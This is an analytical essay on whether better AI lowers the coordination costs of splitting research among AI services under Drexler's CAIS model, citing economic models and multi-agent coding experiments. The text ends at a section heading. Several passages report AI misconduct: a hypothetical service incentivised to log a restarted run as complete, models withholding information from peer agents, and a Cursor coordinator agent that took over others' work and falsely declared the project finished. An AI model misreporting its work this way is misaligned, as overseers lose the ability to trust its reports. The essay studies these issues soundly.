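# Whether More Capable AI Services Shrink the Coordination Costs of Decomposed Research

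## What does it cost to split research among AI services, and what is the reply?

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of advanced AI in which general capability comes from a large and growing collection of bounded services, rather than from one all-purpose machine. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the model. A service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded time and resources. The main alternative is an integrated agent, one AI system that plans and carries out a whole project in a single continuing line of work.

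Developers could automate scientific research with or without splitting it among services. Splitting it adds coordination work, because the services must hand work to one another and something has to combine the results. Defenders of CAIS reply that AI can do the combining too, so coordination should get easier as AI improves. Whether that works depends largely on what the coordination involves, which is easiest to see in a small case.

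### One experiment, six services

Suppose a lab wants to know whether a language model learns better when it sees short documents before long ones than when it sees them in random order. Six services share the job: one searches the literature, one forms a hypothesis, one writes the code, one runs the experiments, one analyses the results and one writes the paper. A handoff is any transfer of work or information from one service to another.

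The search service reads forty papers and passes on a two-page summary. In an appendix to one of the papers, a team reported that a similar ordering helped only because the reordered runs trained on more text in total. The search service reasonably leaves this out, because nobody has yet proposed an experiment for which it would matter.

The hypothesis service then proposes, in a paragraph of English, that putting short documents first will lower the model's final error. The coding service has to turn "short" into a rule, so it counts any document under 500 words as short. But in the proposal, "short" meant short for a document of its type, because news stories and legal contracts differ so much in length. The program runs without crashing under either reading.

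The experiment service requires jobs in a different format, so the coding service also writes a wrapper that passes in settings and returns measurements. Six training runs start, three with each ordering. One of the short-first runs crashes, and the experiment service restarts it from the last saved copy, as it should. But the program reshuffles the documents on every restart, so from then on the run no longer tests the new method. No message connects the coding service's information about reshuffling with the experiment service's information about the crash.

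The analysis service finds that one run's curve looks odd. The coding service has already shut down, so the analysis has to wait while a new copy reads the whole program before answering a question about it. The new copy finds no bug, the odd run stays in, and the writing service reports a modest gain. Then a reviewer asks whether both groups of runs trained on the same amount of text, and the lab has to work back through five handoffs to find out.

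An integrated agent would have done the same six kinds of work. It would have been more likely to connect the crash with the reshuffling, because it would have written the program and watched the run itself. It could still have missed the connection, since a long project produces more material than a system can consider at once, and an agent that condenses its own notes can also drop an appendix. Only the losses that an integrated agent would have avoided count against splitting.

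### Six kinds of coordination cost

Coordination cost, then, covers everything that a lab spends or loses because it split the work. Five kinds turn up in the example.

- Building interfaces. The wrapper is one. A lab pays for it once per connection, and again whenever the component at either end changes.
- Translating between components, as when "short" became "under 500 words". This cost comes back with every new piece of content. It can also go wrong silently, because a file can load correctly after its meaning has shifted.
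- Scheduling and waiting. Time in the queue for processors doesn't belong here, since an integrated agent would queue as well. The hours that the analysis service spent waiting for a fresh copy of the coding service do.
- Context lost in summaries. Whoever writes a summary must guess what the reader will need, and in research the need often appears later.
- Integration and error repair, which means combining the pieces, discovering that they don't fit, and tracing a fault to its source through components that each did their own job properly.

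Six components in a line need only five handoffs, but the appendix mattered to both the hypothesis service and, three steps later, the analysis service. If any component may need to query any other, the lab must maintain 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 channels.

A sixth coordination cost in human teams is conflicting interests. A researcher may want first authorship, a department may defend its budget, and a contractor may keep quiet about a mistake. Copies of one AI model have no careers to protect, so they may have fewer such conflicts. Some could still arise, for example if developers reward an experiment service for completed runs and so give it a reason to log a restarted run as complete. CAIS also calls for some deliberate opposition, with independent services criticising each other's proposals and looking for each other's errors. Drexler holds that these checks depend on diversity among the systems,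 so a lab that uses copies of the same model for every role may reduce conflict but lose some of the checking.

### The CAIS model

Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He was arguing against the idea that advanced AI will arrive as a single agent that rewrites itself, keeps growing more capable and pursues its own goals in the world, which the literature calls an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent. Under his definition, a collection of services has general intelligence if it can build new services. The system that translates a sentence doesn't need to contain the software that builds translators, and developers can test the finished translator before they release it.

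The same approach applies to AI research. If advances in AI gradually automate all human tasks, as the argument assumes, they will also automate the parts of AI research that people still do by hand. One service might search for better network designs, another might tune training settings, and others might build and test systems or monitor them in use, with each improvement available to all the other services. AI would then speed up its own development without any single system modifying itself.

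Drexler grants that an AGI agent would need all the same functions, but it would contain them in one opaque system, whereas CAIS keeps them in separate components with visible connections. In return for the work of coordinating these components, people can test one alone, reuse it elsewhere, limit the information it receives and have an independent checker review its output.

The AGI agent that Drexler criticises is much more powerful than an integrated agent that runs one experiment. A system that takes on a single research project, spends a fixed budget and stops would fit Drexler's description of a service. Drexler also expects complex services to be neither atomised nor monolithic, and calls the degree of integration "a matter of convenience". High coordination costs therefore wouldn't refute CAIS outright, but would push it toward fewer and larger services. If the most convenient size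 were the whole project, CAIS would still hold, but people would lose the points inside the project where they can test and check the work.

### The reply in Drexler's text

Drexler mentions that critics had faulted the model for potentially high development costs, and replies that in practice developers build AI systems from parts. A self-driving car that holds a conversation contains vision, planning and speech components because people had reason to build each of them. Nobody made it by dividing up a seamless whole. This is a fair point about where structure comes from, but it is less relevant to the experiment above, where the parts may all exist already and the difficulty is in connecting them.

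Drexler says little about how the separate services would be joined. He comes closest to the reply when he argues that developers would have no good reason to seal AI development inside one self-improving agent. He says practical considerations favour developing, testing and integrating separate components, and AGI-level technology "could presumably automate such processes". Later, when comparing the complexity of the two models, he describes diverse capabilities "integrated by increasingly automated means". He adds that a full set of services would include one that coordinates the others and presents them to the user through a seamless interface. The coordinator, which divides the work, assigns it and combines the results, is then one more service, though whether it can remain a bounded one is a separate dispute.

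The wrapper in the example is glue code, which lets two existing pieces of software work together. Drexler mentions glue code in a single clause, in a survey of ways to combine neural networks with conventional programs. He lists it with code completion and the adaptation of old code among the tasks that AI might soon help to automate, and says this would make integration easier.

Drexler works out only one mechanism in any detail, and it concerns how a task finds the right service. Deep-learning systems commonly represent an item as a vector, a long list of numbers, arranged so that similar items get similar vectors. Drexler proposes to train vectors for tasks and for services together, so that a task t lands close to the services that perform it well. A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity,

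cos(t, s) = (t · s) / (|t| |s|),

which equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and is near 0 for most unrelated pairs when the vectors have many dimensions. The vector for a task would encode its subject, the kind of output it calls for, and limits on speed or model size. In the example, a request to compare six noisy training curves would become a vector, and the system would pick out the nearest analysis services.

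If no existing service is close enough to the request, a slower system trains a new one on demand, which requires data and computation the first time it is used. The next layer, which is slower still and uses more resources, consists of services that do AI research and development. Large-scale search already took little computation when Drexler wrote. One algorithm could return the 100 nearest neighbours from more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on a single processor, and the retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

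Those figures measure how quickly a system can find a service, but they don't measure how much the service then needs to know. The lab in the example had no trouble finding an analyst, but the analyst didn't know about a crash. Drexler argues that little context needs to be passed on in the first place. He says that knowledge and information flow cluster naturally, so a company gains little by merging the daily work of its organic chemists, financial managers, mechanical engineers and customer-relations staff, and managing them takes only a limited part of what each of them knows. He also calls the tasks of AI research loosely coupled, and gives as examples developing training algorithms, developing benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips.

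Each of those examples is a whole field of work. The six stages of one experiment depend on each other much more, since a detail of the code can change what a curve means. Loose coupling between projects is good evidence that a lab can give different projects to different services, but weak evidence that it can split a single project with as little coordination.

Drexler's second reply is that an integrated agent also has to coordinate its work, because putting a complex task inside a black box reproduces the task's structure there while hiding how it is organised. This has some merit, since an integrated agent still has to get from a hypothesis to a program and can misread its own notes. But a critic of CAIS can accept that both designs must do the same kinds of work and still hold that the work goes faster, with less lost, without handoffs.

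The familiar form of the reply is partly a reconstruction. Roughly, the argument is that coordination consists of tasks such as writing wrappers, converting formats, assigning work and tracing faults, that AI will come to perform such tasks, and that coordination overhead will therefore fall as AI improves, reducing the disadvantage of splitting research. The premise about automating human tasks comes from Drexler, as does the expectation that integration will become more automated. Drexler's discussion of biomedical research also foresees AI systems that take over managerial as well as technical work. Drexler does not spell out the conclusion about falling overhead in those passages. If anything, Drexler makes a stronger claim, that CAIS works "without sacrificing efficiency or generality", which would leave no disadvantage to reduce. None of the passages that make up the reply contains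 an estimate of the overhead.

### Later restatements

Drexler revisited the report in 2023 in light of large language models and conceded that a single model can have broad functionality. In Drexler's view, this significantly but not decisively weakens the argument that general agents must be more complex to build. It also supports the case for AI services, because developers can adapt one general model to many focused roles, and components that all read and write ordinary language should need fewer custom interfaces.

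Drexler's more recent essays focus more on coordination. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes progress in AI research as many tools steadily removing friction, and adds the key premise of the reply, that "the task of coordinating tool use is itself a task". *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* addresses cost most directly. It observes that few groups attempt the laborious integration of many components into one powerful system, then says that "implementation barriers are flattening". A June 2025 article in *AI Prospects*, listed by Drexler, says in its subtitle that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role", so that a broadly capable model is one service among others.

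*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's retrospective on two years of these essays, describes orchestration as now central to AI practice. It recommends organising AI work like a large human institution. Competing systems propose plans, people choose among them with AI advice, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks with set budgets, and monitors report problems so that the plans can change. Drexler points out that human organisations have reached the Moon this way, with no unified agent in control. Those organisations also devoted a great deal of resources to coordination, and the essay does not estimate how much AI systems would need.

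The evidence in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* mostly concerns single tasks that came to require much less effort. Researchers derived gradients, the quantities used to adjust a network during training, by hand until software such as Theano took over the job. Better search methods often made choosing training settings at least ten times more efficient than naively trying every combination. The closest case to automated handoffs is AutoML, a family of platforms that pass work from data checks to model selection, then to tuning and performance monitoring. Drexler describes these workflows as routine. Their designers can specify in advance what information each stage must pass to the next, which the lab with the reshuffled documents could not do.

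## What would it mean for coordination costs to fall?

Someone who expects AI to bring coordination costs down could have any of four quantities in mind:

- the cost of one handoff
- the total cost of coordination over a whole project
- coordination's share of everything the team spends
- the team's net advantage, which is what one integrated agent would spend to get the same result minus what the team spends.

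The reply to critics of CAIS depends mostly on the net advantage, because a lab choosing between a team and an agent wants to know which is better value. Handoff costs can fall without the team gaining on the agent. The numbers in the calculations below are invented, and the models are illustrations rather than estimates.

### When the work gets cheaper too

Suppose the lab with the document-ordering experiment spends $80,000 on the work itself and $20,000 on coordination, or $4,000 for each of its five handoffs. One integrated agent could do the whole project for $110,000. It has no coordination costs, but at each stage it is a little less efficient than a service built for that stage. Then better AI cuts the cost of the work to a tenth for both the team and the agent, and cuts the cost of coordination to a fifth.

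| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per handoff | $4,000 | $800 |
| Total coordination cost | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Team's total cost | $100,000 | $12,000 |
| Coordination's share of the team's cost | 20% | 33% |
| Agent's total cost | $110,000 | $11,000 |
| Team's net advantage | $10,000 | −$1,000 |

Coordination now costs a fifth of what it did, but the lab should still switch to the agent. Coordination's share of the total cost rose because the work got cheaper faster than coordination did. To stay ahead of the agent, the team needed to spend less than $3,000 on coordination, which meant cutting that cost by a factor of more than 6.7.

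A rise in coordination's share of the team's costs doesn't always make the team more expensive than the agent. If the agent had cost $130,000 to begin with, it would cost $13,000 afterwards, and the team would still be cheaper with coordination at the same 33%. The example also assumes that better AI cuts the agent's costs by the same factor as the cost of the team's work, which may not be true of real systems.

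Measures of cost can diverge in real systems too. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of one to 32 AI agents build web applications such as an online shop and a library system. They counted tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. As teams grew, tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while total tokens rose throughout. The paper treats eight as the optimum because tokens per agent are lowest there. But a lab pays for all the tokens, and a single agent used the fewest. Neither count includes the quality of the finished application, so neither shows which team size was worth the money.

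### When cheaper handoffs lead to more handoffs

So far the lab has kept the same six services. If handoffs come to take little effort, though, it may want to divide the work more finely so that each service can specialise more.

Let n be the number of components in the team, and measure everything per component, so that a larger team counts as better only if each component gets more done. Each component produces a gross output of B n^a and loses c n^b to coordination. B measures how good the components are at the work, and c how expensive coordination is. The exponents a and b set how quickly the gains and the costs grow with the size of the team. Both are above zero, and b is larger than a, since otherwise coordination would never catch up with the gains and no team would be too large. Net output per component is

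B n^a − c n^b.

At the best n, a slight increase would add exactly as much to coordination cost as to gross output:

a B n^(a−1) = b c n^(b−1).

Multiplying both sides by n and rearranging gives

(c n^b) / (B n^a) = a / b.

The left side is coordination cost as a fraction of gross output, and the right side doesn't contain c. So a lab that always picks the best team size will lose the same fraction of its output to coordination, however far c falls.

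If a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, a team four times as large doubles each component's gross output but multiplies its coordination cost by eight. With B = 90, the best team size n is 30/c. When c is 3, the best team has 10 components, each with a coordination cost of about 95 and a net output of about 190. When c falls to 0.3, the best team has 100 components, each with a coordination cost of 300 and a net output of 600. Coordination takes a third of gross output in both cases. An agent working alone has no coordination cost and would produce 90, so a component's advantage from being in the team rises from about 100 to 510.

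If the lab had stayed at 10 components, coordination costs would have dropped to about 9.5 per component, but net output would have reached only about 275. The lab puts more resources into coordination because they now yield a greater return. Rising coordination costs therefore don't refute the reply, and anyone who measures these costs in real systems needs to check whether the teams have grown.

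This result depends on strong assumptions. One is that the lab can keep dividing the work, with gains that continue at the same rate. If the project has only 20 useful parts, then at c = 0.3 the lab stops at 20 components, and coordination takes about 27 out of 402, or 7%. Another is that b stays fixed as c falls. Better tools might instead lower b by slowing the growth of coordination costs with team size. If b fell from 1.5 to 1, the fraction lost to coordination would rise from a third to a half, because the lab would expand further.

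In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first published in 1992), Becker and Murphy use the same formula to explain how far people specialise. They conclude that the limit is usually the cost of combining specialists' work, whereas Adam Smith had argued that it was mainly the size of the market. They point out that any large city has many specialists with nearly the same skills, who could divide their field more finely if market size were all that held them back. In one of their examples from research, historians who each covered only a few years would know those years better but would have to coordinate with several colleagues, since events depend on what happened in the years before.

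In their model, better knowledge raises B, which also makes larger teams worthwhile. With the exponents above, a 1% fall in c raises net output by about 0.5%, and a 1% rise in B raises it by about 1.5%. Progress on the work itself therefore raises net output about three times as much as the same percentage of progress on coordination.

AI services may well gain less from specialising than people do. Becker and Murphy assume that people start out identical and become different through training and practice, so dividing the work helps because nobody has time to get good at everything. Copies of one AI model start with the same skills. They can still gain from working in parallel or from having less material to keep track of, and developers can train some of them for particular jobs. But Becker and Murphy note that if output per member didn't rise with team size at all, the best team would have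 one member. Low coordination costs are therefore a reason to split a project only if the split itself brings some benefit.

"As AI improves" is ambiguous too, because AI can get better at the work without getting better at working together. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, separate these two abilities. They call them competence and coordination, and in their worked example the best size for a firm is

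m = 1.75 / (1 − y) − 1,

where y is the average coordination ability of its members. At y = 0.75, which they assign to most of the humans in the example, the best firm has six members. At 0.95 it has 34, and at 0.99 it has 174. From y = 1 upwards there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per member. Competence doesn't appear in the formula at all. A more competent AI raises output at every size and leaves the best size where it was.

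Becker and Murphy get a different answer because they treat coordination as a separate cost, which shrinks relative to output as output grows. In the model of Imas and colleagues, poor coordination loses a proportion of what the firm would have produced, so the loss grows with output. Research has both kinds of cost. Writing a wrapper takes the same effort whether the experiment is important or trivial, but overlooking an appendix does more damage when more depends on the result.

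### Reliability

Handoffs can also get more reliable, but a lab can again use up the improvement by adding more of them. Suppose that each handoff succeeds 99% of the time, that failures are independent, and that a single failure ruins the project. The chance that 50 handoffs all succeed is 0.99^50, or about 61%. At 99.9% reliability, it is about 95%. But if the lab then divides the work so finely that it needs 500 handoffs, the tenfold increase in handoffs offsets the tenfold drop in the failure rate, and the chance falls back to about 61%.

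Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, a project that employed over 1,000 people at its peak. His book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) makes a similar point about schedules. Any one task might go as planned, but a large programming project chains many tasks end to end, and the probability that they all go well is vanishingly small.

A single failure needn't ruin a project if the lab catches it in time. A check that finds and repairs nine failures in ten raises a handoff's reliability from 99% to 99.9%. But the lab has to run that check on every handoff, including the 99 in 100 that were fine, which adds to the coordination cost. Checks also work badly on silent errors, such as the coding service's rule for "short". And if the checker is a copy of the same model, it may well make the same mistake, so the two failures are no longer independent.

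### Links

Brooks also gives the standard argument for why large teams slow down. The effort of linking every part of a task to every other part grows as n(n−1)/2, so the lab's six services have 15 channels. This is why Brooks held that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

With a hub, each component communicates only with a coordinator, so n components need n links. Ten components need 10 links with a hub and 45 if they all communicate with each other. A hundred components need 100 and 4,950 links, respectively. If the cost per link falls tenfold while the team grows from 10 to 100 components, the total cost of the links stays the same with a hub but rises to 11 times its original level if all components communicate with each other.

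Brooks preferred Harlan Mills's "surgical team", an arrangement close to a hub. One of the team's ten members designs and writes the program, and the others support that person as editor, tester, toolsmith and so on. Brooks describes the system they produce as the product of one mind, or at most two. A project of 200 people then has only 20 minds to coordinate. Wu and colleagues built an AI version with a coordinator at the hub. It was competitive with other multi-agent systems on quality and used about as many tokens, but it took longer to finish.

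Sending everything through a coordinator reduces the number of links, but it also collects the information in one place. If 100 services each send a two-page summary every round, the coordinator has 200 pages to read each time. It can take in all of them, which requires understanding much of the project, or it can skim and risk missing the connection between a crash in one report and a reshuffle in another.

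Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models how large a team a human manager can handle with the help of AI. If each worker takes up a fraction c of the manager's time, the manager can handle at most 1/c workers. AI shrinks the routine part of c, but a floor f may remain, made up of consequential decisions about the direction of the work when nobody can easily try the alternatives first. The maximum team size then approaches 1/f but never exceeds it.

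Suppose each worker takes 10% of a manager's time, with 8% going to routine work that AI can reduce and 2% to a floor that it can't. The manager can handle 10 workers. If AI cuts the routine part to a tenth, each worker takes 2.8% and the manager can handle about 35. Further improvement in the routine part can't raise that number past 50. Without a floor, the same tenfold improvement would allow 100 workers, and further improvement could raise the number without limit.

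Farach assumes the floor rather than measuring it, and says that applying the model to someone who supervises AI agents would need a separate test. Unlike a human manager, an AI coordinator can be copied, though the copies would then have to coordinate with one another. Research does involve the kind of decision Farach describes, such as choosing which of three hypotheses to test when the training budget covers only one. That decision stops being a floor if computation becomes cheap enough to test all three.

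### Why cheaper coordination might favour larger organisations

Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that although markets can coordinate production through prices, firms exist because using a market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating contracts. A firm avoids some of these costs by putting someone in charge, but it becomes harder to run as it grows. It therefore tends to expand until organising one more transaction inside the firm costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm.

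In a footnote, Coase adds that most inventions change both sets of costs. The telephone made it easier both to manage distant staff and to buy from distant suppliers. Whether such an invention makes firms larger or smaller depends on which cost it lowers more.

The choice between a separate service and an integrated agent is similar. Better AI can make it easier to pass a task to a service, but it can also help one agent keep track of a longer project. If it helps the agent more, the agent should take over some tasks that used to go to separate services, even though handing them off has also become easier.

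Economists have drawn opposite conclusions about how falling coordination costs affect firms. Malone, Yates and Benjamin predicted in 1987 that information technology would lower these costs and so shift activity from hierarchies towards markets. *The Headless Firm* (2026) applies this to AI agents and predicts that the efficient firm will shrink, but unevenly, because some tasks rely so heavily on shared records that they will stay together.

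*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes how AI could lead to much larger firms. People can communicate only so fast, know more than they can put into words, and mostly dislike work. The paper suggests that these obstacles to growth are intrinsic to humans but not to AI. If AI lowers the cost of combining very different capabilities in one firm, an economy of many specialised firms could suddenly become one of a few very large firms. In the model of Imas and colleagues, a single giant AI firm takes over a sufficiently large market once y passes 1. They present this as a scenario, not a forecast.

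The version of this argument closest to the CAIS debate is Wei Dai's blog post *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Wei Dai observes that companies stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than headcount. Many of those costs come from differences in values, which are why managers have to monitor employees and why sellers hide what they know from buyers. Copies of one AGI, or AGIs that all try to do what the same person wants, could simply ask each other for the truth. Wei Dai concludes that almost all internal coordination costs would disappear, and sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy.

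Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the argument may not apply to CAIS. Services optimised for different tasks could still have principal-agent problems, which arise when one party acts for another but has aims of its own. Wei Dai agreed, and argued against Drexler that if separate services have these problems and copies of one AGI do not, competition will push developers from CAIS towards AGI. Dai added that a self-modifying agent would improve itself faster than a collection of services with the same resources. Shah accepted that this counts against one of Drexler's arguments, but thought the main case for CAIS was that it looked easier to build.

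Shah also doubted at first that conflicting values were the main problem in large organisations. In Shah's experience, the difficulty was that a company's plan was too large and complicated for any one employee to understand, even if every employee was perfectly loyal. By the end of the exchange, Shah had come to think that principal-agent problems are the larger cost. Wei Dai remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had remarked that people with perfectly matched values can still coordinate quite badly.

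Even if Wei Dai is right about values, it doesn't follow that one agent should do all the work in a single continuing line. The "one AGI" in the post is a large number of copies, which would still have to pass work to each other. Wei Dai even suggests they could adopt what Hanson calls the divisions model, in which each division of a company runs much like a separate firm and a chief executive looks for the rare cases where the divisions gain by acting together. A set of research services built from one model and working for the same lab would get most of the same benefit, but it would also keep the coordination costs that have nothing to do with values. The search service in the ordering experiment had no reason to hide the appendix, and a copy with identical values would have left it out too.

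## Can AI write the interfaces and do the integration itself?

The reply in defense of CAIS is that AI will learn to do the tasks that make up coordination, such as building interfaces, translating between components and integrating the results. Nearly all the evidence comes from software, because anyone can run a finished program to see whether its parts fit.

### Building interfaces

Connecting ten AI systems to ten tools can take a hundred separate wrappers. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in late 2024, cuts that to twenty programs, one for each system and one for each tool. Each tool comes with a machine-readable list of its functions and the inputs they need, and any AI system that follows the protocol can read the list and call the functions. Agent2Agent, which Google announced in 2025, similarly connects agents to each other. An agent publishes a "card" that describes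 its skills, and other agents can then send it a task, follow its progress and collect the result. In the document-ordering experiment, such protocols might have saved the coding service from writing its wrapper, but they would have passed along the word "short" unchanged.

People write these standards in advance and can't foresee every exchange. In *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024), Marro and colleagues proposed that models could write their own. Two agents start in ordinary language, which is flexible but takes a lot of computation because a language model has to process every message. If they keep exchanging the same kind of message, they agree on a fixed format, record it in a document that other agents can reuse, and write conventional code to handle it, so that routine messages no longer need a language model. Epoch AI's *Why future AI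 agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would stop relying on elaborate prompts to coordinate teams of agents and would train models to cooperate.

More recent experiments tested how well models agree on an interface. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave two coding agents separate requests that affected the same program. Some pairs of requests needed a shared interface, because the code would fail if, for example, one agent wrote a lookup function that returned a list and the other expected a dictionary. On 35 such pairs, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded 86% of the time. Two agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, succeeded 57% of the time. Letting them exchange messages raised that to 77% at best and used about 1.4 times as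 many tokens as the single agent.

The agents mostly discussed the right things. In 74% of these conversations they reached a concrete agreement, such as what to call a function or who would edit which code. But they checked for messages mainly at the start and end of a turn. As a result, across all the tasks, they left about a third of the messages unread and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit.

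These agents worked for different people and had no coordinator, so the test was harder than what a lab running its own services would face. When one agent saw both requests and delegated each to a subagent, the success rate was also 77%.

Once an agent knows what the other component expects, writing the connecting code is close to a solved problem. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026), agents wrote small wrappers around four functions while a scripted change renamed some of the functions, added a required input or altered what they returned. Agents that didn't know about the change produced an average of 2.5 new test failures per run. A message of about 130 tokens describing the change cut that to 0.04. On functions from Django, a widely used web framework, 97% of runs failed without the message, and the message rescued 82% of runs. The messages were complete and accurate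 because the experimenters generated them from the finished change. An agent halfway through its work may not be able to send one as good.

### Translating format and meaning

A language model can easily convert a table to another file format, and if it makes a mistake, the receiving program will often reject the file. Differences in meaning are harder to detect. In an example from Xia and colleagues, one agent speeds up a shop's software by keeping a temporary copy of each price, and makes the existing update function clear that copy whenever it changes the price. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Each change works alone, and the two combine without conflict. But when somebody uses the new function to cut a price from 100 to 80, the shop keeps charging 100 because that function doesn't clear the old copy.

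*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes three levels of conflict. A textual conflict stops the software from combining two edits, and a build conflict stops the combined program from compiling. In a semantic conflict, the program compiles, but its parts rely on contradictory assumptions. Standard tools report textual and build conflicts automatically. The stale price and the coding service's rule that "short" means under 500 words are both semantic conflicts.

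It isn't clear how common semantic conflicts are. Xia and colleagues also took 417 pairs of related changes that Django's developers had accepted and had agents redo each pair separately. Only one of 834 runs produced a new failure when they combined the results. They suspect the developers had made the changes compatible during development and review, in which case the low rate partly reflects earlier coordination by people.

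Services have also become more alike since Drexler's report, because adapting one general model now costs far less than training a separate one for each task. If the general model costs $1 billion and each adaptation costs $1 million, a hundred services cost $1.1 billion, while training a hundred such models from scratch would cost $100 billion. The lab's six services would therefore probably be one model with six sets of instructions. As copies of one model, they would have a common language and may well interpret an ambiguous word the same way.

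Agents that share a language can still fail to pass on the right information. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four copies of a model choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all have favour the wrong option, and the decisive facts are split among them. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

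*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that several widely used models withheld information that other agents needed, even though senders lost nothing by sharing and agents were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. A small bonus for sharing helped those models. Models that shared readily but were bad at the task did better with an explicit protocol.

Using one model in every role also leaves less to gain from specialisation, but some specialisation survives because general models are expensive to run. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had teams of agents rebuild the database SQLite from its manual. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the rebuild cost $10,565 when GPT-5.5 did both the planning and the coding, and $1,339 when Claude Opus 4.8 planned and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, wrote the code, with similar quality.

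Independent checking suffers more, because copies of one model behave alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. In another, agents were free to build anything impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Cursor tried to restore some diversity by running reviewers on different models and giving them different information, for example only the code or the full record of how an agent wrote it. No single reviewer caught everything, but together they caught more. Lin suspects that this contributed a lot to the quality of the results, though Cursor didn't test it separately.

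### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Agents working in parallel can produce parts quickly without producing a working whole any sooner. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with a team in which a main agent could delegate to subagents. On tasks whose tests check each module separately, the team passed 47% of the tests after five minutes, compared with 17% for the single agent. On tasks whose tests run the whole program, the team had no early lead. Its main agent wrote the file that joins the modules after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 minutes for the single agent.

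Early in 2026, a researcher at Anthropic set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a much larger program, a compiler for the language C. As Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the agents had no coordinator and couldn't message each other. They worked like this:

1. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software Git made the second one choose another.
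2. The agent worked on its own copy of the code.
3. It merged in what the others had done meanwhile, resolved any conflicts, uploaded the result and deleted its claim.
4. A new session then started with an empty memory, and relied on notes that earlier sessions had left in the project.

Conflicts were frequent, and the agents resolved them without help. The setup worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of independent tests, because each agent could pick a different one. The agents got stuck when they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. This was one giant task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

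Carlini solved this by dividing the problem for the agents. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, and further rounds could narrow down which ones. This let the agents work on different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took another round of testing.

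Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. But the programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off, and it still needed GCC for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to prevent this, but never fully solved the problem. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison reports the view of Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, that the compiler resembles a competent textbook implementation.

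The $20,000 covers both the work and the coordination, and Carlini didn't try the same task with only one agent for comparison. So the project shows that AI can integrate code on this scale, but we can't tell from it how much the integration cost.

### Cursor's equal agents and its integrator

Cursor's flagship project was a web browser built from scratch. In January 2026, Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked on it at once for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. One of Cursor's engineers told Willison that the number of agents running at once peaked at about 2,000. Lin says the project used trillions of tokens but gives no dollar cost, and later conceded that the browser fell far short of polished software.

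In Cursor's first design, all agents were equal. They used a shared file to see what the others were doing, and had to lock the file before claiming a task. Agents held locks for too long or never released them, and 20 agents did about as much work as one to three. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's edit only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. That reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the difficult parts.

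In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes how Cursor next gave separate agents the jobs of planning, leading the work, carrying it out and judging whether it was finished. This helped, but the slowest worker held everyone up, and the plan couldn't change until the next round. Cursor then gave both planning and leadership to a single agent, which soon began to stop other agents, do their work itself and announce that the project was finished when it wasn't. Lin thinks it had too many roles at once.

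In the version that worked, planners write no code. A planner can pass part of its area to a subplanner, and each worker completes a single task on its own copy of the code without communicating with other workers. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner one report, which includes its concerns and any departures from the plan. In the document-ordering experiment, someone might have learned from such a report that a restarted run had reshuffled its documents.

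Cursor had also created an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts for the whole project. Hundreds of workers had to pass their changes through it, and it quickly became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it and let workers resolve their own conflicts. Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because under that rule a single typo could stall the whole system as many agents rushed to fix it. The error rate stayed small and steady, and Lin recommends a final clean-up before release.

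By July, Lin had partly changed course. Workers were bad at resolving conflicts, and tended either to overwrite the other agent's change or to abandon their own. In the new system, a neutral agent handles only these conflicts, unlike the old integrator, which had to handle all the work.

### Two agents whose changes must fit

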